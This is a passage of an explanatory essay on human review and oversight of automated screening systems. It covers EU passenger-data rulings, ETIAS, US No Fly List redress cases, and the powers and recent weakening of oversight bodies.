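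- The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful, and police must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.
- The software may not use machine learning that changes its own criteria without human involvement.
- After the administrative procedure, the person affected must know enough to decide whether to go to court.

The judges reasoned that people can't properly review or contest a match unless someone can work out why the program flagged the passenger. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, describes the ruling as a ban on "black box" algorithms for scoring passengers' risk. Under the ruling, people could still use statistical tools to help write fixed criteria that a reviewer can read.

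According to the judgment, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five of every six people the automated comparison had flagged. European Commission figures for 2019 are similar. For every 100,000 passengers, software flagged 590, and reviewers passed 110 of them on to the authorities.

If the reviewers were right, there was only one correct match for every five wrong ones. The override condition then requires a ratio of 0.2, so acting on these matches without review would have been indefensible. But the reviewers may have been wrong in some cases, and the figures don't show how many of the 480 rejected passengers were real suspects, or how many of the other 110 were innocent.

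Reviewers can reject so many matches partly because the check is easy. Bookings often lack a date of birth, so the software may have little more than a name to compare, and a reviewer who finds the date can settle the question in minutes. An analyst trying to work out what is inside a warehouse has no similarly quick check.

The Court didn't say how many false matches would be too many. That gap matters for later screening systems, such as those discussed in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived at all. Human review spares most wrongly flagged passengers a police inquiry, but an official still has to look into their affairs first.

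The ruling also limited how much data states can gather and keep. States can't routinely screen flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the ruling cut the time units can keep ordinary passengers' records from five years to six months.

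The shorter limit protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct permanently. The directive lets a unit store a rejected match so that the software won't flag the same person again, but only while the unit still holds the underlying booking data. A traveller who flies once a year and whose name triggers a false match may therefore need a new reviewer to clear them every time.

### How ETIAS would handle a match

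The EU's next large screening system is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for visitors from almost 60 countries who don't need a visa. They will apply online and pay €20. The software will compare their details with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, and most applicants will get an answer within minutes, according to eu-LISA's *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*.

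Under the 2018 regulation that created the system, the software grants the authorisation automatically if it finds no match. If it finds one, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, have up to 12 hours to check whether the data belongs to the applicant. If they confirm the match or remain unsure, officials in a member state take over. Those officials must normally decide within four days of the application, or longer if they ask for documents or an interview.

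ETIAS will also compare applicants with risk profiles, based for example on groups of travellers who often overstayed. Officials may not refuse anyone automatically because of a match and must assess the person individually. They must record their reasons whether they grant or refuse an authorisation. A refused applicant learns the grounds and can appeal in the country that made the decision.

Nobody knows yet how well this works, because ETIAS is not in operation. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another postponement in August. In July, the Commission had said it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

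In *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, Corry (2026) traces the delay to the Entry/Exit System, a separate database of border crossings. Macedonian news coverage, including Pari's *ПАТУВАЊА ВО ЕУ*, now suggests a 2027 launch. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly gave the same year in a letter to member states before their October summit, but the EU has not announced a date.

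### Getting off an American watchlist

The FBI manages the US terrorist watchlist. Agencies can nominate people to it on reasonable suspicion, a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. People on the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, cannot board flights to, from or within the United States. A traveller who thinks the government has made a mistake goes through these steps.

| Step | What the traveller learns | Who reviews | What stays secret |
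|---|---|---|---|
| An airline refuses boarding | That they can't fly | Nobody yet | Whether they are on a list |
| The traveller files a complaint with the Department of Homeland Security | A case number to use on later bookings | The department checks for mistaken identity | Which record caused the trouble |
| The record turns out to be theirs | Nothing | The FBI's screening centre and the agency that made the nomination | The evidence |
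| A letter arrives | Citizens and permanent residents refused boarding learn whether they are on the No Fly List | The screening centre has finished its first review | Everyone's status on the other lists, and foreigners' status on all of them |
| The traveller asks for reasons and replies | An unclassified summary, if the government can write one | The screening centre, then the head of the Transportation Security Administration | Often the main evidence |
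| The traveller goes to a federal appeals court | A ruling, perhaps with parts removed | Judges | Classified evidence that only the judges see |

Mistaken identity is the simplest problem to fix, because the case number helps airlines tell the traveller from the person on the list. People the government meant to list have a much harder time clearing their names, because they have to answer evidence they may not have seen.

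Citizens and permanent residents can find out whether they are on the No Fly List only because travellers sued. Thirteen people brought *Latif v. Holder*, and in June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the old procedures violated due process because they gave travellers no notice, no reasons and no real chance to reply. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It introduced the present procedures in 2015, and an appeals court upheld them in 2019 even though the summaries given to travellers could leave out evidence.

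A much simpler mistake put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. In November 2004, an FBI agent misread a nomination form and ticked the boxes the wrong way round. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. She used the redress process of the time, and the government replied by letter without telling her whether she was on a list.

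Ibrahim sued, and the agent learned of the mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records and tell her she was no longer on the No Fly List. The form had been available for nearly nine years, and anyone who compared the ticks with the instructions could have found the mistake. The government fought to keep much of the evidence secret, and Ibrahim needed lawyers willing to work on the case for years.

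In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents met him in Sudan, told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to take him off if he informed on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. After he sued, the government removed him from the list in 2016 without explanation. It later declared that it would not put him back on "based on the currently available information", then argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

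The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. To end the case, the government had to show that it couldn't reasonably be expected to list Fikre again for the same conduct, and its declaration didn't show that. The ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid judgment by removing a name from the list during a lawsuit. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, and two of them wrote that the government need not reveal classified information to show that such a case is over.

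Courts can order an agency to correct its records or reconsider a case, and they can set aside a decision to keep someone on the No Fly List. They seldom decide for themselves whether a person is dangerous, and they generally accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

### When secrecy is justified

If anyone could ask whether they were on a watchlist, a terrorist group could use the complaint form to find out which of its members the police had noticed. This argument for secrecy is much weaker once an airline has turned someone away, because that person can already guess they are on the list. The argument for withholding the evidence is stronger, because the evidence might identify an informant.

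In some security cases, British courts use special advocates, who are lawyers cleared to see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with that person. An advocate could have quickly found the wrongly ticked boxes on Ibrahim's form, but would struggle to rebut evidence of a meeting with a suspect if only the traveller could explain why it was innocent.

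The U.S. Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, but agencies can exempt security and law enforcement files. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight. Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, also wants Congress to strengthen privacy rights and independent oversight.

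### What oversight bodies can see and order

Complaints come only from people who know that something has happened to them. Oversight bodies can open files that nobody has complained about, although their powers vary widely.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Nearly all of their department's records | Nothing, they recommend | The president can dismiss them |
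| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | Nothing, it advises and reports | It needs three members to act |
| US Congress | What agencies hand over or it can subpoena | New laws and budget cuts | It acts slowly and depends on agencies to cooperate |
| British Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Tribunal | Surveillance warrants and files | The commissioner's judges can refuse warrants, and the tribunal can cancel them and order deletion or compensation | They deal with surveillance, not air strikes |
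| Dutch TIB and CTIVD | Files of the two intelligence services | TIB can block some operations in advance, and CTIVD can order the services to stop or delete data after a complaint | They don't supervise targeting cells |
| Canadian NSIRA and Intelligence Commissioner | NSIRA can see almost everything except cabinet secrets | The commissioner can refuse some operations, but NSIRA only recommends | NSIRA can't compel a change |

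Most of the oversight bodies that can give orders supervise surveillance. The Dutch complaints body could hear a case about a wrong match in an intelligence database, but a wrong nomination to an American target list would fall mainly to the Pentagon's inspector general and Congress.

Oversight bodies cannot easily obtain the records of an automated assessment. The law lets the defence secretary stop an inspector general's inquiry that requires sensitive operational plans if national security demands it, though Congress must then be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) follows the erosion of such oversight across the executive branch.

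The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse shape. Trump removed its three Democratic members the same month, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican whose term was due to end in January 2026. Two of the dismissed members sued, and their case was still open in November, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies. Unless the Senate has since confirmed new members, the board has at most one member and can't open a formal investigation.

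Congress held a hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Patriot shootdowns and the experiments on automation bias support that warning. But members can't judge from a hearing how well the reviewers in a particular cell perform. They would need review times and results from tests with planted errors, which the Pentagon could give them in a closed session. Congress has more leverage through its control of the budget, which one bill already uses to demand the delayed investigation into the Minab strike.

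The Department of War memorandum *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (9 June 2026) allows staff to cite in public only casualty figures that the department has cleared for release. They may not treat a figure as authoritative if it comes from a group the US has designated as terrorist or from a government body that such a group controls. If they have no credible figure, they must say that the department can't provide an assessment. The rule covers public testimony as well as press statements.

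The department's reason is that adversaries inflate casualty figures for propaganda, and they sometimes do. The memorandum covers only public communications, so internal investigators can still use any figure. But after a strike in territory that a designated group controls, the first count of the dead will often come from that group. If the Pentagon replies that it has no assessment, legislators and journalists have no official figure to compare with that count.

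### Recent reviews of automated tools

Ayoub (2026) warns in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology so quickly that, without better oversight, it could endanger lives and civil liberties. Official reviews of automated tools have so far produced mostly recommendations.

The privacy board published a report on the terrorist watchlist in January 2025, days before the dismissals. Its staff published another that May, on facial recognition at airport checkpoints, but it carried less weight because there was no working board. Agencies did not have to make changes in response to either report.

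The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had begun to govern its use of AI but needed to do more to ensure appropriate use. The department accepted all 20 of the report's recommendations, which dealt mainly with policies, inventories and monitoring. Following them might improve the department's records without showing whether its officers catch wrong matches.

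In 2015 the same office ran undercover tests of airport screeners, who missed nearly everything, and the department responded much faster. On the day ABC News reported the result, the department moved the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration to another job, and it ordered new training for screeners. An inspector who planted false matches at a border post, or false targets in a copy of a targeting system, would get a failure rate just as hard to dismiss.
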